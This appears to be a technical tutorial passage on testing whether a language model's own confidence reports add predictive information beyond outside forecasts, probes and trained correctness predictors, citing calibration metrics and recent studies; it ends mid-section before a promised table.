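# Testing whether an AI model's self-assessment adds information beyond external predictors

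## What the test asks

A language model's self-assessment is its own prediction or report about its behavior, such as whether it will succeed at a task, whether it will refuse a request, or whether the answer it has just given is wrong. People can forecast the same events without asking the model, using the difficulty of the question, the scores of other models, or the model's own past results. If those forecasts already contain all the information in the self-assessment, there is little point in asking for it. Most of the tools for testing this come from older forecasting problems, such as solar flares, financial risk and hospital triage.

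In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of contracts to write Python code. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code worked and cost $1 if it failed. The model had an even chance of success, so accepting or declining every contract would have earned nothing on average. Accepting only the contracts it would complete successfully would have earned an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

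In that experiment, the model made the choice. Suppose instead that an operator makes it, knowing that the model has succeeded on 45% of similar tasks. Accepting would lose 10 cents on average, so the operator is about to decline. The operator then asks the model for its probability of success and gets 0.9.

The operator can interpret a 0.9 from the model by checking how often tasks that looked the same from outside and got the same answer have succeeded. If the model gives 0.9 for nearly every task, the operator learns nothing from it. If the model usually gives 0.98, a 0.9 may mean the task is more likely than usual to fail. But if tasks with an outside forecast of 0.45 and an answer of 0.9 have succeeded 70% of the time, the operator should accept, and can expect to make 40 cents.

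### The terms

The 0.9 is the model's self-assessment. The model can state it in words, or we can use the probability the model gives to one answer of a yes/no question. For example, a model that puts 0.7 on "yes" and 0.3 on "no" has a self-assessment of 0.7. An external predictor is any forecast of the same event made without asking the model, like the operator's 0.45. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so working code counts as 1 here.

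A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to make a prediction from a model's internal activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) uses a logistic regression on the activations at the end of the question, before the model answers. For one question, it might return a 0.62 probability that the model will answer correctly. Nobody asks the model to assess itself, so a probe counts as an external predictor even when it uses activations from the same model whose success it predicts.

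The remaining terms describe how good a forecast is. For example, four tasks have forecasts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The tasks at 0.9 and 0.6 succeed, and the other two fail.

Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, of 100 tasks with a forecast of 0.8, about 80 should succeed. Four tasks are too few to check this properly, but their average forecast is 0.65 and their success rate is 0.5, so the forecasts are overconfident by 0.15 on average.

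Discrimination is how well the forecast ranks successes above failures. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. The four tasks make four pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher forecast in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

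The Brier score and log loss penalise both poor calibration and poor discrimination. For a forecast p and outcome y, the Brier score is (p − y)², and log loss is −ln p after a success and −ln(1 − p) after a failure. The four tasks average a Brier score of 0.225 and a log loss of 0.65, slightly better than the 0.25 and 0.69 from always forecasting 0.5. Both penalties are lowest on average when the forecaster states the true probability. If that is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, and stating 0.9 gives 0.25. Log loss penalises false certainty much more heavily. A single forecast of exactly 0 for something that then happens makes the average infinite. This happened to a Korean agency's forecasts in the solar-flare data that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues analysed in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023).

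The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Logistic regression adds the contributions of its predictors on this scale. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.8 has log-odds of 1.39. Adding another 1.39 raises the probability to 0.94.

### Four questions that come apart

Discussions of whether a model "knows what it knows" often run four questions together:

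- Is the self-assessment calibrated?
- Is it more accurate than the outside forecast?
- Does it add information to that forecast?
- Does what it adds come from privileged access, meaning information about the model's own state that the model can use and an equally informed outsider cannot?

A yes to one of these questions guarantees very little about the others. For example, a model might give itself a 0.95 chance of success on half of its tasks and 0.85 on the rest, but succeed on only 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. Its raw answers have a Brier score of 0.47, while an outsider who gives the overall success rate of 0.4 every time scores 0.24. The model is therefore neither calibrated nor more accurate than the outsider. But anyone with a record of its past answers and results can replace 0.95 with 0.6 and 0.85 with 0.2, which lowers the score to 0.20 and beats the outsider.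 This combination of overconfidence and useful information is common in practice. Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident, and most still discriminated between successes and failures better than chance.

The solar-flare forecasts show the same reversal in practice. Dimitriadis and colleagues split each average Brier score into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for discrimination, and a constant for how uncertain the events were. The Korean forecast was well calibrated but discriminated poorly, and scored 0.184. A forecast from Trinity College Dublin scored worse, at 0.193, but 0.034 of that was miscalibration. Without the miscalibration penalties, the Dublin forecast scores better, at about 0.16 against 0.18.

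A model's self-assessment can be well calibrated and still be worthless. The outsider who gives 0.4 every time is perfectly calibrated, but if the model did the same, the operator would learn nothing about any particular task.

A weaker forecaster can also improve a stronger one. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, describe an outcome that depends on two things, only one of which an algorithm can see. A human expert sees both but uses them crudely, and can be much less accurate than the algorithm while still supplying something it lacks. (They found this pattern in physicians set against a more accurate risk score.) Here is a version with numbers. An outside rating sorts tasks equally into easy ones, with 85% success, and hard ones, with 20%. The model's answer is either high or low, each on half of the easy tasks and half of the hard ones:

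| | Model's answer high | Model's answer low |
|---|---|---|
| Easy by the outside rating | 95% succeed | 75% succeed |
| Hard by the outside rating | 35% succeed | 5% succeed |

When each source is used as well as possible, the rating alone has a Brier score of 0.144, much better than the 0.234 for the model's answer alone. Using both improves the score to 0.128.

A model's self-assessment can also be more accurate than an outside forecast and still add no information. Suppose the outside forecast gives a success rate of 0.9 for easy tasks and 0.6 for hard ones, while the true rates are 0.7 and 0.2. If the model answers 0.7 and 0.2, it is calibrated and more accurate than the forecast, but it adds no information because a lookup table could convert the forecast into the same answers.

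### The null hypothesis

The test proper concerns the question about added information. Write Y for the outcome, S for the self-assessment and X for the external information. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is

Y ⊥ S | X

The null hypothesis is that the outcome Y is independent of the model's self-assessment S given the external predictors X, so P(Y = 1 | X, S) = P(Y = 1 | X). If it holds, someone who already knows X would not change their estimate of the probability of success after learning S. Alur and colleagues formulated their test of human experts this way, and the mathematics is the same for a language model.

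They also illustrate the test by exchanging the forecaster's answers on two tasks with identical X. If the null hypothesis is true, the exchange does not worsen the fit between answers and outcomes on average, because the answers carried no information specific to their tasks. If the answers fit the outcomes better in their original places than after many random exchanges, that is evidence against the null hypothesis. A more common method puts S and X into one logistic regression and checks whether S improves the fit.

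The null hypothesis is stated without reference to calibration or accuracy, but it determines whether S can improve an ideal forecast's expected score. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) proved in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting* that extra information never worsens this score under any penalty for which the true probabilities are the unique best forecast, such as the Brier score or log loss. The expected score stays the same only if the outcome is independent of the extra information given what the forecaster already had. For the Brier score, the gain is the average squared change in the probability when S is added. In the table above, the model's answer moves the probability by 0.10 on easy tasks and 0.15 on hard ones. The squares average 0.016, which equals the fall in the Brier score from 0.144 to 0.128.

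An ideal forecast states the true probability given the information. But a formula fitted to a few hundred past tasks can predict less accurately when S is added, even if S is informative.

### The answer depends on X

Testing whether a self-assessment adds information requires specifying the external information it is meant to add to. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) shows this unusually clearly because it keeps the self-assessments fixed and changes what they are compared with. Twelve models answered questions from 38 tasks and then rated, from 1 to 10, their confidence, the effort involved, and several other things. One analysis used prompt length as the external information. Others used difficulty ratings from Claude Opus 4.7, a model outside the twelve, which separately judged how hard each item would be for a college graduate and for a language model.

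The table shows how much each self-rating added, averaged over the twelve models. The measure is McFadden's pseudo-R², the fraction by which a forecast reduces log loss compared with always predicting the overall success rate.

| External information X | Confidence, standard tasks | Effort, standard tasks | Confidence, hard tasks | Effort, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 0.061 | 0.097 | 0.072 | 0.095 |
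| Difficulty for a graduate | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Difficulty for a language model | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Both difficulty ratings | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

A model's stated confidence appears useful when the baseline is prompt length. It adds about five-sixths less on standard tasks when the baseline is a single integer rating from another language model. Effort adds more than confidence over prompt length, but slightly less over the rating. On the hard tasks, confidence remained statistically significant over the rating in only six of the twelve models.

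The remaining gain may still overstate the value of asking the model to rate itself. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that a single rating from a single model is a noisy measure of difficulty. A self-rating can add to it merely by being a second noisy measure of the same thing. The meaning of the test result also depends on the form of X. If X is the full set of features available to outsiders, rejecting the null hypothesis means that S could improve any algorithm that uses those features. If X is one forecast built from them, rejection means only that S improves that forecast, and a better outside forecast from the same features might have done as well.

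### Privileged access

Hunger is an everyday example of privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes that a person can tell they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to rely on outward signs. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) give a contrasting case in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping subject's temperature and shows the subject the thermometer when they wake. The subject can now report a fever correctly, but so could anyone else in the room.

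Much of what models report about themselves may be inferred from evidence that outsiders also have. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, for instance how often they would abandon a correct answer under pushback. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with what they did. When they were asked instead about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The average measured behaviour of other models, which can be found without asking the model anything, had a correlation of 0.53. A positive correlation between self-report and behaviour is therefore poor evidence of privileged access. However, these correlations are for each predictor on its own, so they don't show whether a model's self-predictions would add anything to the average for other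 models.

The hard part of the definition is "equally informed". Researchers have given the outsider quite different resources:

- Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, give the outsider the input. A report shows privileged access only if it depends on internal states that nobody could recover from the input alone.
- *Looking Inward* (2024) gives the outsider a training record. A second model learns from the same examples of the first model's behaviour, and the first must then predict itself better than the second can.
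- Song and colleagues give the outsider a computing budget. The model's route to the information must be more reliable than any that a third party could use at equal or lower computational cost.

Each definition in effect picks an X, so a finding of privileged access depends on that choice, just as a finding of added information does. Without some limit such as the computing budget, an outsider who could read every activation could in principle recover anything the model could, and nothing would be privileged. The budget also means that a model can have privileged access and still add no information. If the operator has already run a probe that extracts the same signal using more computing, the model's answer is redundant.

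Results so far differ by task and method. *Looking Inward* found that every model it tested predicted its own behaviour better than the other models could. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran the same kind of comparison on two small models predicting how changes to a prompt would alter their answers. It found no advantage for self-prediction. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

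The operator with the coding contract can benefit from a self-assessment even if it contains no privileged information. If the model's answer of 0.9 improves the outside forecast of 0.45, it is useful regardless of its source. The source matters when the operator considers alternatives, because information that is not privileged is available elsewhere, perhaps from a second model or a better record of past tasks. Asking the model for such information will become less useful as the outside forecast improves.

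## Recording the model's prediction about itself

To find out whether the model's self-assessment of 0.9 adds information to an outside forecast of 0.45, the operator needs a record of past tasks with the outcome, outside forecast and self-assessment for each. Careless recording can hide information the model had, or credit it with information that came from elsewhere.

### The outcome

The operator should decide on the grading rule before collecting any predictions. For a coding contract, success could mean that the code passes a given set of tests. Refusals need a more careful rule, because people disagree about what counts as one. Even short factual answers are easy to misgrade, and marking correct answers wrong makes a rightly confident model look overconfident. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two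 models 100 trivia questions and graded them by matching their answers to a list. The models scored 86% and 88%, but the rule treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers. After the researchers checked every answer marked wrong and dropped one disputed question, the scores were 90.9% and 91.9%.

The outcome can be the result of one attempt or the success rate over several. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) sampled 30 answers to each question, and *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) sampled 50. If a model would succeed on 70% of its attempts at a task, a single attempt measures that rate with a standard deviation of 0.46, compared with 0.08 for the average of 30 attempts. But if the operator can run only 3,000 attempts, trying 3,000 tasks once each will usually give the regression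 more information than trying 100 tasks 30 times each.

The outcome must also match the question the model was asked. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, require the confidence score and the grade to refer to the same answer. If the model rates an answer it has already given, the outcome is whether that answer was right. A success rate over fresh attempts is a suitable outcome only when the model makes its prediction before answering.

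### When to ask

A prediction made before the attempt can help the operator decide whether to accept a contract. Asking after the attempt often gives a more accurate prediction, but by then it can only help decide whether to use the result. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models for their probability of success both before and after answering. On mathematics, the average AUC for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.61 before answering to 0.77 after, but on logic problems their earlier predictions were better at separating successes from failures.

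The improvement in a model's self-assessment after an attempt doesn't show that the model knows something about itself, because an outside predictor can read the attempt too. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, predicted the success of Llama 3.1-70B on scientific coding problems from surface features of the text, such as length and hedging words. The AUC was 0.54 with the question alone and 0.86 with the attempted answer included. A self-assessment made after the attempt should therefore be compared with an outside forecast that also uses the attempt.

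Models may also favour their own answers. Kim and Kang asked models to rate answers without saying who wrote them. The models' stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones, and it tended to favour their own mistakes.

For a long task, the operator can also ask for a prediction partway through. The checkpoint should be the same for every task, such as after ten steps. If the model chooses when to report, the timing may reveal how the task is going. Tasks that finish before the checkpoint have no mid-task prediction, so the mid-task results apply only to longer tasks.

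### The form of the answer

A yes/no answer is the simplest to collect, but it doesn't distinguish a model that is 51% sure from one that is 99% sure. Moran and Whiting used this form to compare 20 models, partly because models use graded scales differently. They also asked some models the same question 20 times, with random variation in the output, and used the share of yes answers. This share can take 21 values but requires 20 calls. It measures how consistently the model says yes, which need not match its estimated chance of success. A model that expects to complete a task 70% of the time could say yes every time.

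Short numerical scales lose information too. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tried five scales on seven models and measured how well confidence separated right from wrong answers. The 0–5 scale, which has one more value than a 1–5 scale, did worst for every model. The 0–20 scale did best, ahead of 0–100.

A model's percentage rating is much coarser than it looks. On the 0–100 scale, the six models in Dai and Wang's main experiment used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers. The wording of the prompt also affects the rating. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, 4% to 9% of the ratings crossed a threshold of 0.8. The operator should therefore use the same prompt throughout.

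Where token probabilities are available, they can make a stated percentage finer. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, averaged over the digits the model could have written:

expected percentage = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d)

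For example, if the model writes "95" but gave the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, with the units digit certain to be 5, the probability-weighted average is 92. On one set of film reviews, averaging this way increased the number of distinct values from 8 to 630. Across four datasets, the AUC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so most of the added detail did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

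The probability of the token "yes" is also continuous and takes only one call to get, but many commercial services don't return token probabilities. The probability is harder to interpret for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. That reasoning may already have settled the answer, in which case a probability of 0.99 doesn't reflect the chance that another run would have reached "no".

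### What ties do to a regression

A regression can't separate tasks that have the same self-assessment and the same outside forecast. In the earlier example, the model succeeded on 95% of the easy tasks where it gave a high answer and 75% of those where it gave a low one. If it instead answers "95%" for every easy task, the 0.01 improvement in the Brier score on those tasks disappears. The regression then shows no added information, although a better question might have revealed some.

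When most answers are tied, the fit also depends heavily on the few that are not. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave one of its three most common numbers on 92% of Dai and Wang's questions. At that rate, only about 24 tasks in a sample of 300 would have a different answer.

Answers of exactly 100% also cause a problem because their log-odds are infinite. Gemini gave this answer on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Replacing 100% with 99% gives log-odds of 4.6, while 99.9% gives 6.9, and this arbitrary choice can change the fitted slope. It is safer to treat each common answer as its own category and use past results to estimate how often the model is right when it gives that answer.

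### Separate contexts, hidden forecasts and logged budgets

The model should make its prediction in one context and attempt the task in another. Otherwise, asking for the prediction could change the attempt. For example, a model that has just written that it will probably fail may give up sooner. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) uses a suitable procedure. It asks for a prediction, then presents the original question again without mentioning confidence, and finally shows the model its answer and asks for a second rating.

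Some evidence suggests that having a model solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same response distorts the rating. Miao and Ungar looked for a direction in a small model's activations that distinguished high from low stated confidence, and another that distinguished high from low accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in one response, they were opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. But combined prompts don't always give poor ratings. The two models tested by Meyer and colleagues stated their confidence along with their answers, and their ratings had AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94.

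The operator must also record the self-assessment before showing the model any outside forecast. Models readily use such information. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B predict whether another model's answers were right. Its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.80 when they added five graded examples of similar questions. A model that sees the operator's forecast of 0.45 might copy it, and the test would then miss anything the model could have added. If the model sees the past results behind that forecast, it may pick up outside information that the forecast left out, and the test would wrongly credit the model for it.

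Finally, the record needs to include how much computation each self-assessment used. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that confidence scores generally improve with more computation. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' comparison, a single stated confidence took 1.7 times as much computation as an answer alone, and an average over four samples took 6.8 times as much. Some models use the extra computation to solve the problem they are being asked about. Testing for privileged access under Song and colleagues' definition also requires these measurements.

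### What counts as the model's own word

Researchers use "confidence" for several different signals, and only some of them are self-assessments:

- A verbal report is what the model states when asked about itself, so it counts.
- An output probability counts only if it belongs to an answer about the model's own behaviour, such as "yes" to "Will you solve this?" The probability of the words in an ordinary answer is an external predictor, because nobody asked the model to assess anything.
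- A probe is an outsider's reading of the activations, so it remains an external predictor.
- Agreement between repeated answers is a record of behaviour, so it is external as well.

Whether an answer's token probability or the model's stated confidence performs better can depend on the prompt used to measure the probability. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its grade and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. Averaged over five models and four datasets, token probability had an AUC of 0.57 after a bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.70.

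In the open models Kale tested, the best probes beat stated confidence by 0.05 to 0.15 in AUC. This supports using a probe where one is available, but not relying on the model's stated confidence.

### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model works out its confidence before or after being asked for it. The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating. The model's activations at any point depend only on the text up to that point, so if they contain a confidence estimate at the line break, the model must have computed it before seeing the request.

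The researchers found such an estimate and showed that the model uses it. Pushing the activations at the line break towards high confidence raised the stated rating, and pushing them towards low confidence lowered it. Doing the same one token later had no effect. When the researchers copied these activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, even though the question and answer had not changed.

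They then stopped the position that outputs the rating from reading other parts of the prompt. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, while blocking the line break changed about 21%. Gemma therefore seems to compute its confidence as it finishes the answer, store it just afterwards and retrieve it when asked for a rating. They think other routes may contribute too.

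Stated confidence also reflected more than token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. This extra variation may not help predict correct answers, however. Average token probability predicted them better than stated confidence did, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. The regression is needed to test whether stated confidence adds information beyond token probability. The experiments also used ratings of existing answers, so a prediction made before an attempt may work differently.

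### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), a term still in common use. They sampled an answer, showed it to the model with the question, and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True". Without examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination.

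Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to a model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the share of 30 sampled answers that were correct. They called this prediction P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". After training on trivia, it had an AUC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. P(IK) is closer to a probe than to a verbal report, because it comes from an added output that the researchers trained on graded answers. They also recognised that this output might be learning how hard a question is in general.

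Later work replaced the extra output with an ordinary question. Xiao and colleagues asked models whether a named model "will respond correctly" and used the probability of "yes" as the prediction. Researchers can ask any model this question about any other, and Xiao and colleagues found that models generally had no advantage in predicting themselves. The meaning of P(True) has also widened. Xiao and colleagues use it for a token probability, while Meyer and colleagues use it for a number the model states in a second call. A record labelled only "P(True)" therefore doesn't identify which was measured.

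### The data table

Kale's record for each item has the question, answer, grade, and predictions before and after. The operator needs a few more columns to run the test and check it later. Tasks where the model gave no usable self-assessment should stay in the table with that field left blank, since they may be unusually hard.

| Column | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| item | Task identifier | 0417 |
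| group | Task family, used to keep similar tasks together | data cleaning |
| model | Exact version and settings | version and date |
| split | Whether the task is for fitting or testing | test |
| x | Outside forecast, with one column per forecast | 0.45 |
| x_info | Information behind the outside forecast | past results |
| s_raw | Advance self-assessment exactly as given | "90%" |
| s_before | The same answer as a probability | 0.90 |
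| s_during | Self-assessment at a fixed checkpoint | blank |
| s_after | Self-assessment after the attempt | 0.95 |
| s_prompt | Wording and answer format for each self-assessment | version 3, 0–100 |
| s_context | Everything the model could see each time | before: task only |
| s_cost | Tokens, calls and tools for each self-assessment | before: 212 tokens, 1 call |
| answer | The attempt that the grade refers to | saved code file |
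| token_score | Probability of the answer's tokens, and the prompt used | blank |
| probe | Probe's prediction, and when it was taken | 0.62, before attempt |
| attempts | Number of attempts | 1 |
| successes | Number of successful attempts | 1 |
| y | Outcome of the recorded attempt | 1 |
| grading | Rule, grader and any corrections | all tests pass |

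## Building the external predictors it must beat

The operator's forecast of 0.45 is only the model's success rate on similar tasks. If the model's answer of 0.9 improves on that forecast, the reason may be that almost any extra information would. The operator could make a better forecast without asking the model, and should test the self-assessment against it. The table lists seven kinds of external predictor, roughly from weakest to strongest.

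| Predictor | What it needs | What it costs | What it means if the self-assessment adds to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The model's past results on similar tasks | Almost nothing | The self-assessment helps tell tasks apart |
| Question features and topic | The text of the task, or ratings of it | Nothing for length, a model call or more for ratings | It contains more than those features |
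| Embedding of the question | An embedding model and graded answers | One call to a small model | It contains more than the subject and style of the question |
| Other models' results | Their graded attempts at the same task | A full attempt by each model | It contains more than the difficulty those models share |
| Model trained on the target's record | Thousands of graded answers | A training run, then a short call per task | It contains more than the patterns training found in past results |
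| Evaluator that reads the attempt | The answer or transcript | A call per attempt, longer for long transcripts | It contains something the evaluator didn't get from the attempt |
| Probe on the target's activations | Access to the activations, and graded answers | Minutes to train, almost nothing to run | It uses something the probe missed |

The order can change with the data, and the operator can use several predictors at once. An evaluator that reads the attempt is a fair comparison only for a self-assessment made after the attempt.

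### Base rates and question features

A base rate gives every task in a group the same forecast, so it can't rank tasks within the group. Using smaller groups makes it a stronger predictor. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) reports that Llama-3-8B correctly answered 73% of the yes/no questions in the Mintaka trivia set, but only 40% of those with numerical answers. If a model's self-assessment varied only by question type, with higher values for yes/no questions, it would predict success better than the overall success rate, but a separate success rate for each question type could give the same improvement.

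Question features can also predict grading errors. In the ParaRel dataset, the only accepted answer to the question of what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor can learn that answers to questions about someone's field are often marked wrong.

Question length is a weak predictor. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used it to predict success on mathematics problems, with AUCs from 0.46 to 0.73 across models and settings. A linear model that weighted the words in each question had AUCs of 0.58 to 0.72 on mathematics problems and reached 0.86 on coding problems for one small model. Beating question length is therefore weak evidence that a self-assessment adds information, because the question's wording might have provided the same information.

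Difficulty ratings are a better choice than embeddings. In Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), a language model rated each question on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge it demands. These ratings predicted success on individual questions better than embeddings did, especially on new kinds of task. But they took a lot of work, since the 16,108 questions required 289,944 ratings.

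The ratings should describe difficulty for a language model, since people may find different tasks hard. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared model difficulty with human difficulty on competition mathematics, using students' results to measure human difficulty. A probe trained on the model's results predicted its failures better than human difficulty did. The correlation between the probe's estimates and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as the model did more reasoning.

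### Embeddings and other models' results

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Seo and colleagues embedded questions with a model of only 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to know many of the answers. They then trained a classifier on the embeddings to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier had an AUC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, without any information from inside Llama. A self-assessment with an AUC of 0.7 on these questions might therefore contain no information beyond the type of question.

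Other models' results on the same task measure its difficulty more directly. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, combines them by giving each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply it to coding agents, which consist of a language model and a scaffold (the tools and prompts around it). The model and the scaffold each have an ability:

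log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

For example, if the abilities are 0.3 and 0.2 and the difficulty is 0.7, the log-odds are −0.2 and the probability of success is 0.45.

Evaluators normally estimate a task's difficulty from other agents' attempts at it, which can be expensive. Ge and colleagues cite an average of $350 to $500 to run one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. Nobody will have attempted a new contract, so the operator has to estimate its difficulty from its features. Ge and colleagues do this with embeddings and 15 ratings by a language model, and their forecasts were more accurate than predictions based on each agent's average success rate on all four benchmarks they tested. However, some of their features come from the reference solution and the tests. An operator deciding whether to accept a contract wouldn't have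 a solution, so those features don't belong in the outside forecast.

### Predictors trained on past answers

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned language models on records of which questions a target model had answered correctly. The main experiments used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The target models wrote free-form responses, averaging 198 tokens, and a judge model with access to the correct answers graded them. Each target model had about 10,000 graded responses for training and 3,500 for testing.

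The table shows the predictor's AUC with three different inputs for predicting whether Llama3.1-8B was right, first after training on Llama3.1-8B's record alone and then after training on the records of eight models.

| Input | Llama3.1-8B's record | Eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

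A predictor given only the question has to learn which kinds of question the target gets right. If it is also given the option the target chose, it can use its own knowledge of the subject to judge that answer. The full response adds the target's wording and any written reasoning.

#### The swap test

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether a model has an advantage in predicting its own accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which questions Llama would answer correctly. Given only the question, Llama was right 77.6% of the time and Qwen 78.2%. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done about as well. The AUCs are more informative, and they were also close, at 0.747 for Llama and 0.753 for Qwen.

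The gap was larger in the reverse test, where Qwen predicted itself with an AUC of 0.763 and Llama predicted Qwen with an AUC of 0.732. With 3,500 test questions, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.01. Qwen may have a small advantage in predicting itself, or it may just be the better predictor, since it also predicted Llama slightly better than Llama predicted itself.

When the predictors also read the responses, the stronger model was clearly better. Qwen had an AUC of 0.875 for Llama's answers, and Llama had 0.788 for its own. Qwen answers more of the material correctly, scoring 83.5% on MMLU, so it can detect more of Llama's mistakes. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern without fine-tuning. Among five smaller models, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of every one.

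#### One predictor for many models

Since models had little or no advantage in predicting themselves, Xiao and colleagues trained a single predictor, which they call a generalized correctness model, on the records of eight models. It was based on Qwen3-8B, and its average AUC across the eight was 0.866, compared with 0.825 for predictors each trained on one model's record. Much of what it learned seems to apply to models in general. In the version that read only the question and the chosen option, leaving out the target model's name lowered the AUC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

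The next table compares this predictor with three models' own P(True), the probability each model gave that its answer was correct. Accuracy is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecasts and the observed success rates.

| Model being predicted | Forecast | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Its own P(True) | 0.798 | 0.584 | 0.200 |
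| | Trained predictor | 0.822 | 0.849 | 0.025 |
| Phi-3-mini | Its own P(True) | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.042 |
| | Trained predictor | 0.800 | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | Its own P(True) | 0.870 | 0.861 | 0.074 |
| | Trained predictor | 0.871 | 0.877 | 0.029 |

The predictor had no training data from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B, but it still ranked their answers better than they did. Its advantage over Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, was small. The calibration comparison is a little unfair, because the predictor had learned from thousands of graded answers and the models' own forecasts hadn't been adjusted using any. The AUC comparison avoids this problem, since rescaling a forecast doesn't change its ranking. Still, even Llama3-70B's P(True), with an AUC of 0.584, could contain information the predictor lacks.

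The predictor takes only about an eighth of a second per question. Operators who can't train a model can show an existing one five similar graded examples and prompt it for a forecast. With Qwen3-32B, this took about 2.6 seconds per question, and one test of 3,511 questions used more compute than training a predictor for a single model.

The predictor transferred less well to new datasets than to new models. After training on MMLU, it had an AUC of 0.896 on TriviaQA, the same as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data, or roughly 700 answers, reduced the error to 0.031. The predictor in these tests read the target's responses, so the result doesn't show how well a question-only predictor would transfer.

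### Probes on the target's activations

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a very simple probe could predict success from the question alone. They recorded a model's activations at the end of each question, before it answered. They then averaged the activations for questions it went on to answer correctly, and did the same for those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

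w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

The probe scores a new question by how far the model's activations lie along this direction. The researchers trained probes for six open models on trivia questions, and compared the probes with the models' stated confidence and with two predictors trained on embeddings of the same questions. The table gives AUCs averaged over the six models. Only the first column shows results for the same kind of question as the training data.

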